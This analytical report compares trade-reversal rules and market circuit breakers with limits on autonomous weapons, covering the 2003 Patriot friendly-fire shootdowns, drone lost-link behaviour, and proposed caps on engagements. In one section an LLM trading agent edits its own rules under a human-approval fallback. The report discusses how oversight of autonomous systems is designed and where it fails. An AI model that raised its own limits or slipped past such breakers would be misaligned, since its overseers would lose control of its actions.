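Markets can reverse some completed trades. After the 2010 flash crash, U.S. exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60 percent or more away from earlier levels. They chose that figure after the crash, and until they announced it, traders could not know which trades would be cancelled.

In September 2010 the SEC (2010) approved fixed thresholds for canceling trades when the new single-stock trading pauses did not apply. If a disruption affected between five and 19 stocks, exchanges would cancel trades at least 10 percent away from a reference price, usually the last sale before the disruption. If it affected 20 or more, the threshold was 30 percent. The rules also let exchanges depart from the normal thresholds when an exchange's own systems malfunctioned, but not when a trader's did.

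Knight's fault was in its own router and affected 154 stocks, so the 30 percent threshold applied. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trades in 140 stocks and cancelled some in only six, as WGBH (2012) reported on the day. In those six, it cancelled trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 a.m. at prices at least 30 percent above or below the opening price.

One of the six was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares had closed at $3.50 the day before and reached $14.76, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. If the stock opened at $3.50, the exchange would have cancelled purchases at $4.55 or above, and Knight would have had to keep any shares it bought for less.

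If the same fault had affected only ten stocks, the threshold would have been 10 percent. The SEC later found price moves of more than 10 percent in 37 stocks where Knight did most of the trading, so the lower threshold would probably have led to reversals in many more than six. The rule made trades hardest to reverse in the largest accidents. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, the current version of a parallel rule for off-exchange trades, justifies this on the grounds that so many trades may be involved that the market needs "immediate finality".

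Knight wanted more of its trades cancelled, but the SEC refused to make an exception to the rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012), a post by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation.

Knight's counterparties had a strong case for letting the trades stand. Suppose a dealer sold Knight 10,000 shares at $13 and covered the sale by buying 10,000 from someone else at $12.90. If an exchange cancelled only the sale to Knight, the dealer would be left with 10,000 unwanted shares, and if the price then fell back to $10, would lose $29,000 because of someone else's mistake. Several firms raised this problem with the SEC in 2010 and suggested correcting the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it, so that everyone would at least know what they owned.

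European venues must likewise be able to reverse trades when their own systems malfunction, but the venue's systems did not malfunction in Citi's mistaken sale in Stockholm.

U.S. exchanges have since shifted further from cancelling bad trades to preventing them. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Chicago, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022) describes a change, adopted by several exchanges, that lets trades inside a stock's moving price band stand during normal hours, with a few exceptions. NYSE Chicago argued that the bands could offer better protection than cancellation because they prevent most bad trades. Exchanges can still cancel trades mainly where the bands don't apply, such as before the market opens.

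A military force can only prevent unwanted attacks by its own systems, because nobody can reverse an attack that has hit its target. Whoever sets an action cap should therefore assume that every action it allows is permanent.

### Weapons already on their way

A stop command to an air-defence battery prevents the next launch, but its effect on anything already in the air depends on the weapon. Some missiles accept a command to abort or change target, but artillery shells and unguided rockets do not. If a missile relies on guidance from the ground, switching off the whole battery would leave it flying unguided, which could be worse than letting it continue.

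A loitering munition, a drone that circles while it looks for a target and then dives into it, is the closest military equivalent of an open order. Until it dives, someone with a working link can call it back. An exchange can cancel a trader's open orders without the trader's help because it holds them, but the instruction to attack is stored on the drone. If the recall command cannot reach the drone, nobody can cancel the attack, and the commander may not learn that the recall came too late.

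A trading program can stop in the middle of a calculation without harm, but a drone that shuts down in flight will crash, perhaps onto people. A drone's stop command therefore has to handle its weapons and its flight separately, for instance by locking the weapons and sending the aircraft home.

In engineering, a safe state is a condition that a system can enter after a failure without causing harm. A trading program with no open orders is close to a safe state. The firm may miss some profit or hold an unwanted position for a while, but it can usually wait. For an air-defense battery under attack, holding fire may be the most dangerous option. If six missiles are approaching and a stop command takes effect after the battery has destroyed two, the other four will continue toward whatever it was defending.

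Some military systems can stop almost as safely as a trading program, unless troops under fire are relying on them for an attack. If a planning system stops recommending targets, or a drone stops searching for them, the result is usually a delayed or missed attack. A cap that ends in a full stop is therefore easier to justify for these systems than for a defensive battery.

### When a weapon loses its link

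The designers of an uncrewed system must decide in advance what it will do when it loses contact with its commander. They have several options, and each has risks:

| Response to a lost link | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | The attack can still succeed | The target has changed, or the commander has called off the attack |
| Hold fire and return to base | No further attacks without contact | Friendly forces may not expect the aircraft and may fire on it |
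| Hold fire and circle | The mission can resume if the link returns | The aircraft runs out of fuel or the enemy shoots it down |
| Land or self-destruct | No later attack is possible | The aircraft is lost and may injure people on the ground |
| Fire only in self-defence | The system can still protect itself | It may mistake a friendly aircraft for an attacker |

Cancelling orders is a sensible response for an exchange because it works reasonably well for almost every firm, but no response in the table works as well for almost every weapon. Returning home may suit a reconnaissance drone but is impossible for a missile battery. An enemy can also trigger whichever response the designers chose by jamming the link.

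A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in the ten seconds that Cboe's recommended setting allows before the system responds to a lost signal. A shorter delay would reduce that distance, but the drone would then abandon missions whenever a hill briefly blocked its signal.

A cap stored on the weapon still works when the communications link is lost. A drone with two engagements left can carry out at most two more attacks, however long it stays out of contact. But a weapon that is cut off can't have its allowance renewed, so a defensive unit that used up its allowance would have to stop firing even if it were still under attack. Designers could let such a unit keep firing at missiles coming directly at it, but the cap would then not limit those shots.

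### Falling back to human approval

A system can also lose some of its autonomy without stopping. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) described an example in October, a trading agent built on large language models, which ran at live market prices with simulated money. Each night the agent reviewed its trading and proposed changes to its own rules.

For the first two and a half weeks, every proposed change needed the human operator's approval. He approved four and rejected two, both of which had passed all the automatic checks. For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect without his approval if they passed the checks. The agent made 56 changes this way, and the checks blocked none. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, after a median of eight days.

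During those five weeks, a circuit breaker tied to the agent's losses was the backstop. The software tracked the account's highest value. If the account fell more than a set fraction below that peak, further rule changes would again need human approval. With a 10 percent limit and a $100,000 peak, for example, the breaker would trip once the account fell below $90,000. It would not halt trading. Only a person could restore the agent's freedom to change its rules, even if the account recovered.

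The breaker never tripped, so nobody knows whether it would have acted early enough, or whether the operator would have found the cause of the losses before resetting it. Loss is also an imprecise warning sign, because a bad rule may do no damage for weeks, and a general market fall could trip the breaker when the agent had done nothing wrong.

AllPath also shows how a partial stop can be dangerous even in trading. Four strategies stayed in draft status for days. The system did not monitor drafts, so the automatic sales meant to limit losses were off, yet every screen showed the strategies as normal. Zhang responded with a permanent "not monitored" label. He also exempted orders that close an option position from the limits on order value, because a control that prevents the operator from closing a position is itself dangerous.

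A battery could use the same staged design. After nine of its twelve permitted engagements, or after one that the crew judged a mistake, it would keep tracking targets but fire only when the crew approved each shot. An officer would have to restore automatic firing. The crew could still defend themselves, which a full stop would prevent.

The weakness is the time approval takes. AllPath's operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on the first six proposals, and in one case more than three days. The delay did little harm because the proposals were mostly adjustments to longer-term strategies. A battery crew might have 40 seconds before five missiles arrive together. If each approval took 15 seconds, they could approve only two shots in time. A breaker that counts engagements is also most likely to trip during a heavy attack, when the crew has the least time to approve every shot.

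## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003: would a cap have prevented them?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, U.S. Patriot air-defence crews had as little as a minute to decide whether to fire. Patriot missiles intercepted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles that was meant to fight at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, busier airspace, where mistaken identity is much more likely, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic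 missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. defence secretary, reported that by 2003 Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and the Army trained operators to trust the software.

### A Tornado classed as a missile

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew fired in self-defence, instantly killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

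The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry, which found that several failures had coincided:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The descending Tornado met them.
- The battery sent the Tornado an encrypted radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado didn't answer. Its IFF equipment had probably lost power, a fault that might not show in the cockpit.
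- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code called Mode 1, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of air traffic.

The crew had about a minute to decide. In a thesis on the accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) judged the radio relay too slow for them to have consulted headquarters in that time. U.S. Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

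### A missile track with no missile

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

Two days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to a U.S. F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. No limit on Patriot launches could have prevented this, because the battery never fired.

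On 2 April a U.S. Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White was returning to its carrier from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the operators more confident that the others were right. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed White.

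Hawley describes the order differently. In his account, electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The Patriot missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

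Hawley's version explains more than Central Command's summary, which left out how operators had mistaken a plane for a much faster missile. Hawley also led the Army's study of how its crews had performed. If he is right, nobody knowingly authorised the shot.

### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days of fighting, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each real target. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* cites an Army count of at least 23 missiles fired by Iraq, including cruise missiles and others the Patriots didn't engage, which would lower the ratio to about 1,800 flights per missile.

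Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. Real targets were so rare that, even at this rate, two of the 11 engagements by U.S. batteries, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. At half that error rate, the batteries would still have shot down one friendly aircraft for every nine enemy missiles they engaged.

### Why limits on pace and totals would have failed

Patriot units fired far too rarely to trip a rate limit. The Army had up to 40 units in the war, so 11 engagements in 30 days averages one per unit about every 109 days. The two shootdowns were ten days apart and almost certainly involved different batteries, since one happened over Kuwait and the other in central Iraq. For a limit to block the F/A-18 shot because of the Tornado shot, it would have had to cover the whole force and allow only one engagement in any 11 days. Under that limit, the batteries could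 have fired at no more than three of the 11 targets, leaving at least six ballistic missiles unopposed.

A cap on total engagements would have had a similar problem. Even a cap of one engagement per battery would have allowed the Tornado shootdown, unless that battery had already fired. A lower cap across the whole force would have reduced mistakes only by also reducing successful defence. If the force had been allowed five engagements instead of 11, and the two mistakes were equally likely to come at any point in the sequence, it would on average have hit 0.9 friendly aircraft instead of two and engaged 4.1 ballistic missiles instead of nine.

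Caps work much better when the harm comes from many small actions. Roughly:

**harm before the cap stops the system = actions allowed × harm from each action**

Knight Capital lost about $115 for each of its 4 million faulty trades. A limit that let through 10,000 of them would have cost about $1.2 million, which the firm could easily have survived. But a Patriot battery limited to a single engagement could still kill two people. Mizuho's single mistaken share order is the closer financial parallel, since a price check could have stopped it but a throttle could not.

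Some friendly-fire accidents do involve repeated shots. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* examines how, in December 2024, the cruiser shot down one U.S. Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. A cap of one engagement might have protected the second jet but would not have saved the first. Patriot could have had a similar accident in 2003. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes operators seeing false targets labelled as incoming ballistic missiles. A battery in automatic mode could have fired at several of these in a row, and a cap would have limited how many.

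A separate cap for each type of target would have been more useful. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, and the Tornado was the only target that a U.S. battery engaged as an anti-radiation missile. If the cap on shots at anti-radiation missiles had been zero, every such shot would have needed approval from headquarters. The crew could not have got approval in time, so the Tornado would probably have survived. This cap would not have affected the defence against ballistic missiles. The case for it relies partly on hindsight, since a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the battery's radar while the crew waited. The cap also would not have saved the F/A-18, which the system classed as a ballistic missile.

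### Checks on each target

Better checks might have saved the Tornado. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. McCarthy notes that headquarters could have sent narrower criteria by voice for the crew to enter by hand. The check existed but was set too loosely, as was Citigroup's $2 billion limit on each order.

A short delay might also have worked. According to the Ministry of Defence, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. A rule that a classification must hold for 20 seconds before anyone can fire would have used a third of the available minute, although nobody knows whether 20 seconds would have been enough. Crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage the shortest-range Iraqi missiles, and the same delay would have used a considerable part of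 that time.

Loading the missing Mode 1 codes would have been a less certain remedy. The board counted their absence as a contributing factor, but Mode 1 and Mode 4 replies both depended on the Tornado's IFF equipment. If that equipment had lost all power, it could not have answered either query.

The software treated a target's failure to answer an IFF query as one sign that it was hostile. A battery can't hold fire on every silent target, the way Citigroup's trading system refused orders with missing data, because a real missile never answers. But it could restrict its fire when its own information is incomplete. For example, a battery with no data link and no Mode 1 codes might be allowed to fire only at ballistic missiles. McCarthy questions whether the Army should let batteries operate in isolation at all where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats.

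Planners could have supplied another check. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for returning to its base, but those procedures did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which would let a battery check whether a suspicious target was following a friendly route.

The F/A-18 is a harder case. If the track was false, asking whether the target was friendly would not have helped, because there was no object on that track to identify. Nor would requiring a second battery to confirm the target, since a second battery did confirm it. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) explains that Patriot radars close to each other could produce "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. Two batteries affected by the same interference cannot provide independent confirmation. Confirmation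 from a different kind of sensor, such as the radar on a surveillance plane or a warship, would have been more useful, but the Defense Science Board found that the links needed to share and match such data were "simply not there".

### Warnings, aborts and manual control

A soft warning would probably have done little for the Tornado. The obvious warning, that the target had not answered the IFF query, would also appear for every real missile. Patriot's culture also discouraged second thoughts. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says it emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question".

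A well-timed warning might have saved the F/A-18. According to Hawley, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready either did not know that this would make them fire or forgot in the heat of the moment. Requiring someone to confirm a single message that the launchers would fire could have revealed the misunderstanding. Unlike Citigroup's 711 messages, this one would have appeared only when a launcher was about to fire.

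The Patriot's nearest equivalent to a kill switch is a command to abort a missile in flight, but operators have very little time to use it. UPI (2003) reported that White died six seconds after radioing that he had seen two missiles launched. Someone would have had to recognise almost instantly that the track was false, just as the operators were becoming more confident in it. An Army board nonetheless thought there had been enough evidence to abort, and recommended a reprimand for the officer in charge. Hawley considered this hindsight, and Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

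Manual operation would have affected the two cases differently. By the Ministry of Defence's account, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to launch, so human approval was already in place and did not prevent the mistake. The F/A-18 would have had a better chance in semi-automatic mode, because returning a launcher to ready would not have fired a missile. The crew might still have approved the shot a few seconds later, since everyone believed the incoming missile was real.

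Standby kept the Patriot from firing but left its automatic mode on, so an order to prepare the system caused it to fire. An action cap could create the same danger if a system that had reached its limit kept a list of targets and attacked them as soon as an officer renewed its allowance. Renewing the allowance and approving the next attack should be separate steps.

### What a forced review could have found

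The strongest argument for a cap is that it could have forced a review in the ten days between the shootdowns. For example, a cap could have suspended automatic fire at every battery after the first engagement of anything other than a ballistic missile, until senior officers had examined that engagement.

A review limited to the Tornado would have found the broad criteria, the missing codes and the missing communications equipment. Fixing all three might still have left the F/A-18 exposed to a false ballistic-missile track. A wider review would have had more evidence. An Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), later found that Patriot sites in different countries had not shared information about the anomalies they saw. Hawley reports that prewar tests had shown the software misclassifying targets, but the Army had neither fully fixed the problem nor taught operators about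 it. According to Ding, pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

Even without a cap, commanders recognized after the Tornado's loss that something was wrong. They put launchers on standby, which contributed to the next shootdown. A compulsory review would have helped only if reviewers had examined the proposed remedy as carefully as the original accident. Batteries would also have been slower to engage real missiles while automatic fire was suspended for the review.

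### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This amounted to a cap of zero that only the Air Force could lift. Hawley says approval would often have taken too long against a ballistic missile, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The Patriots fired no more missiles in that war, and by luck there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

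The Army later replaced standby with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes it as a step back from fully automated operation. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) also lists satellite radios for better contact with higher headquarters and software that identifies and matches targets more accurately. The senior British officer who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and changing the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of IFF failure.

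These measures improve identification or return individual decisions to people, and none limits the number of engagements. They have not solved the problem. By 2017 Army training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the system's classifications, but courses had not become much longer. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

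Other forces have had similar failures since. The investigation into the USS Gettysburg found repeated losses of the data link that shares aircraft positions and several IFF faults, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working.

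## Proposals to cap the pace or number of autonomous attacks

Several groups have proposed limiting how many times an autonomous weapon can fire, and Pentagon policy includes a related limit. None of the Army's repairs to Patriot limited how many times a battery could fire.

Of these proposals, *Preventing a flash war*, an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, borrows the most from finance. It proposes a circuit breaker that would pause military AI on every side of a war. The essay was written by Kyle Brown, who commands a U.S. infantry battalion; Julian Gould, a mathematician and former analyst at an investment firm; and Jesse Hamilton, a former bond trader and soldier who now teaches at Oxford.

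The other limits come from the laws of war and from military policy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes those laws, recommended limits on autonomous weapons in May 2021. A UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) included the number of engagements in its 2025 draft, *Rolling text*. The Pentagon's policy is Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023.

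| Proposal or rule | What it limits | Who sets the limit | Who enforces it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield circuit breaker | How fast a conflict escalates, on a shared index | States, by treaty | Software in every military AI system | Offensive action pauses or slows, and surveillance continues |
| ICRC recommendation | Duration, area and scale of use | States, by treaty | Each state, over its own forces | Not specified |
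| UN draft of December 2025 | Types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Each state | Each state, over its own forces | Not specified |
| U.S. Directive 3000.09 | Time and area in which a weapon completes its engagements | Commanders and operators | The weapon's software, which the Pentagon tests | The weapon stops or asks its operator |

### A circuit breaker for every army

Brown and his co-authors don't think human approval is enough to prevent the flash war they fear. Suppose a system warned that Russian tanks were crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of Polish and Lithuanian territory between Belarus and the Russian enclave of Kaliningrad. The commander would have minutes to choose from the options the system offered and no time to verify the warning, so approval could become a formality.

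They also expect such systems to favour escalation, because a system designed to win a battle may pick the strongest immediate move. They compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate.

Their breaker would work as follows:

1. States agree on an index of escalation. It might combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use.
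2. A treaty requires every military AI system to contain a breaker that responds to the index. This includes planning systems that only advise commanders.
3. If the index rises too fast, the breaker trips in all of these systems and pauses or scales back offensive action.
4. Surveillance and reconnaissance continue, so that commanders can see what is happening while they decide what to do.

The proposal does not include a threshold, a length for the pause or a procedure for ending it. These gaps matter because CME's pause in the 2010 flash crash lasted five seconds, while commanders might need hours to contact the other side and reach any agreement.

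The three suggested measures also change slowly. Two fleets could fire 200 missiles at each other in ten minutes without adding combatants or opening a new front. An index built from those measures would barely move, although this is the kind of fast exchange the proposal is meant to address. The number of strikes per minute would be a better measure, and each side would at least know its own figure.

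### No exchange to run the halt

The main objection, which the paper acknowledges, is that an exchange can halt trading because it controls the market, whereas nobody controls a battlefield. The paper proposes a treaty to address this, citing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as evidence that states can cooperate in this way.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons mostly check physical stockpiles and factories, and they have months or years to do so. Software is much harder to inspect, because a state could show inspectors a working breaker and load a different version the next day. Even the chemical weapons ban has failed at times. Syria joined in 2013, and the organisation's investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons.

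The two sides would also have to agree on the index while fighting. Everyone in a market sees the same price because the exchange publishes it, whereas each army counts enemy troops with its own sensors and spies. Suppose a conflict begins with 10,000 combatants and the breaker trips when the number doubles. If one side counts 21,000 and the other counts 19,000, only the first side's systems will stop. A neutral body could publish a single count, but it would need access to both armies' positions during a war.

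The prisoner's dilemma described in the paper applies here too. Each side would do better in battle by disabling its circuit breaker, whatever the other side did, unless that side could detect the cheating in time to respond.

Paul Scharre said in an 80,000 Hours interview with Rodriguez that there is no good way to call a timeout in war. The interview's summary nonetheless calls circuit breakers "vital". Both views are reasonable, because a halt can be necessary even if no one has found a way to enforce it.

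### An aggressor who stays under the trigger

Brown and his co-authors also concede that a breaker might favour an aggressor who reaches its objectives without tripping it. They offer three replies.

One option is to design the index to catch subtler aggression, which would help against some tactics. Suppose the breaker trips when a force grows by more than 10 percent in a day. A force that grows by 9 percent a day never trips it, yet is more than 13 times as large after 30 days. Comparing the force with its starting size would close this gap, much as brokers can compare child orders with the price at the time of the first one. This comparison would not help against an attacker who takes a small island in one night with few troops and stops there.

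Another reply is to let defenders respond proportionately while the breaker is on. The software would then have to identify the defender, and both sides usually claim to be defending. The exemption could also permit the chain of reactions the breaker is meant to stop. If each side answers every strike with one it considers proportionate, but overestimates the damage it suffered by 20 percent, the tenth response will be about six times as heavy as the original strike. A tighter exemption, such as permission only to shoot down incoming missiles, would avoid most of this, but it would not let a defender recover lost ground.

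Finally, they accept that defenders may suffer short-term defeats and argue that this is better than a wider war. That is reasonable if the defender loses a hilltop, but much less so in another of their scenarios, in which Chinese paratroopers are on their way to Taiwan, because a defender may never recover what it loses in the first hours. The breaker also might not prevent the wider war, since it stops only AI systems and commanders could continue to escalate without them.

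For the same reason, a pause would affect the two sides unequally. Suppose each can carry out 1,000 strikes a day, and one relies on AI for 80 percent of them and the other for 20 percent. If the breaker stops every strike that depends on AI, the first side can still carry out 200 a day and the second 800. The proposal is written for an American government that wants to lead in military AI, so the side that would have to suggest a pause is also the one likely to lose most from it.

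They also suggest that the Pentagon's AI office simulate escalation and test circuit breakers against it. This part needs no treaty. The simulations could at least show whether any index rises early enough to be useful, but they would depend on guesses about how an enemy's systems behave.

### The Red Cross on time, area and scale

The ICRC recommended limits for a different purpose, to let people exercise judgement about each specific attack. It called for new binding rules, including "limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use". It also wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and any that target human beings.

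The laws of war require commanders to judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, but these judgements go out of date. A commander might check that a square kilometre contains only enemy vehicles and send drones to attack them for the next 30 minutes. Three hours later, a convoy of refugees could be crossing the same ground. A time limit might protect the convoy by making the drones stop before the commander's information was too old, whereas a cap of four engagements would not, because the first engagement could hit the convoy.

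But limits on time and area do not reliably limit the number of attacks. If the drones find one vehicle every five minutes, they will attack six in half an hour, but if a column of 50 drives into the area and there are enough drones, they could attack all 50 in that time. The ICRC's third limit, on scale, would cover this, but the ICRC left it to states to define scale and set the maximum.

### "Number of engagements" in the UN draft

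The expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2023 the group concluded that states should limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's draft of 18 December 2025 also lists limits on "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously" among the ways to control a weapon's effects.

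This is the closest of the four to an action cap. The word "autonomously" suggests that a weapon could continue past the limit if a person approved each further engagement, though the draft does not say so. The next clause would prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. If the permitted number of engagements counts as a mission parameter, the weapon could not raise its own cap. The SEC's market access rule similarly stops traders from changing their own limits.

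The draft only recommends these measures, saying that states "should" take them, whereas it prohibits certain other uses of autonomous weapons outright. It also sets no maximum number of engagements and no period over which to count them. A state could allow 10,000 engagements and still comply, just as a broker could set a credit threshold too high for any fault to reach.

The draft also leaves unclear what counts as one weapon system. It describes an autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components. Thirty drones that share data could count as one system or thirty, so a limit of four engagements per system could allow either four attacks or 120. Trading firms can similarly get around a per-session limit by opening more sessions.

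The draft does not cover planning systems, because it applies only to systems that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the U.S. military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. That is about one target every 90 seconds. If people approved those attacks, a limit on autonomous engagements would not have applied to any of them.

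### The negotiations of September and November 2026

Varella (2026), reporting for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, found that more than 40 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft when the group met in March 2026, and more than 70 were ready by the end of that week.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 countries had agreed to it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). On the last day, U.S. and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document, IANS reports. They removed a requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable, and another that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. References to traceability, which would help investigators determine who was responsible for a mistake, were also removed.

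None of the deletions IANS lists concerns the number of engagements. Other evidence suggests that the list of control measures survived in some form. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said at a preparatory meeting the following week that the adopted text still specified how people should exercise control, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Hours before the adoption, Turkey had referred to a paragraph about mission parameters, the subject that came directly after the limit on engagements in the December draft. This evidence is indirect and does not establish that the limit itself survived. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone.

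The final text may also have narrowed what a limit would cover. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair explained that the definition covers a system that chooses its own targets from a category, such as tanks. The definition apparently excludes a system sent against a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If so, a swarm sent to destroy one formation of 40 vehicles could make 40 attacks, none of which would count toward a limit.

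Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for a treaty. The convention's review conference met in November to decide whether to begin negotiations.

The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). More than 100 states had pushed for a new law, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted countries to negotiate one within a year. But the convention requires consensus among its 128 parties, and Russia objected. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. The experts will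 continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

A cap on engagements is therefore at most a recommendation in a text that states are still drafting. Supporters of a binding rule could negotiate elsewhere, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. That approach quickly produced a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

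### States that resist outside limits

Russia objects to additional restrictions on autonomous weapons in general, not only to limits on the number of engagements. At the United Nations preparatory meeting, its delegate said that existing law already covers these weapons and that he saw no convincing argument for adding to it. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

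There is a good practical argument for letting each state set its own number. A warship facing 30 missiles needs far more engagements than a drone searching a town, so any single figure in a treaty would be too low for the ship or too high to restrain the drone. The December draft already allowed for this because it only called for states to have a limit. Russia could have accepted that wording and still chosen every number itself. None of the four proposals would require states to choose and publish a number for each type of weapon, which would be harder to satisfy on paper alone.

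Turkey joined the September consensus but recorded several reservations at the United Nations meeting. It does not want the text to become the basis for a binding treaty. It also does not accept that human control means "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. An action cap is compatible with the second position, since it lets a weapon act without supervision until it reaches the cap.

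Another Turkish reservation would be more damaging to a cap. Turkey understands the text to permit autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits that a person authorised earlier. If a state read this to mean that shots in self-defence do not count, the cap would not cover some of the most dangerous mistakes. Both Patriot shootdowns in 2003 would probably have been exempt, since by official accounts each battery's crew believed a missile was coming at them.

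The United States helped remove safeguards from the UN text, although it has its own rule limiting the time and area of autonomous attacks.

### The U.S. directive and its late revision

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon must test autonomous weapons to ensure that they complete engagements within a time and area consistent with what their commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The directive's first version, from 2012, mentioned time but not area.

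The directive specifies what should happen when a system reaches the limit, which the ICRC's recommendation and the UN draft do not. A person must be involved before the system continues, as with the European throttle on repeated executions. The directive also avoids most of the problems of the battlefield circuit breaker, because the United States applies it to its own weapons and needs neither a shared index nor an enemy's cooperation.

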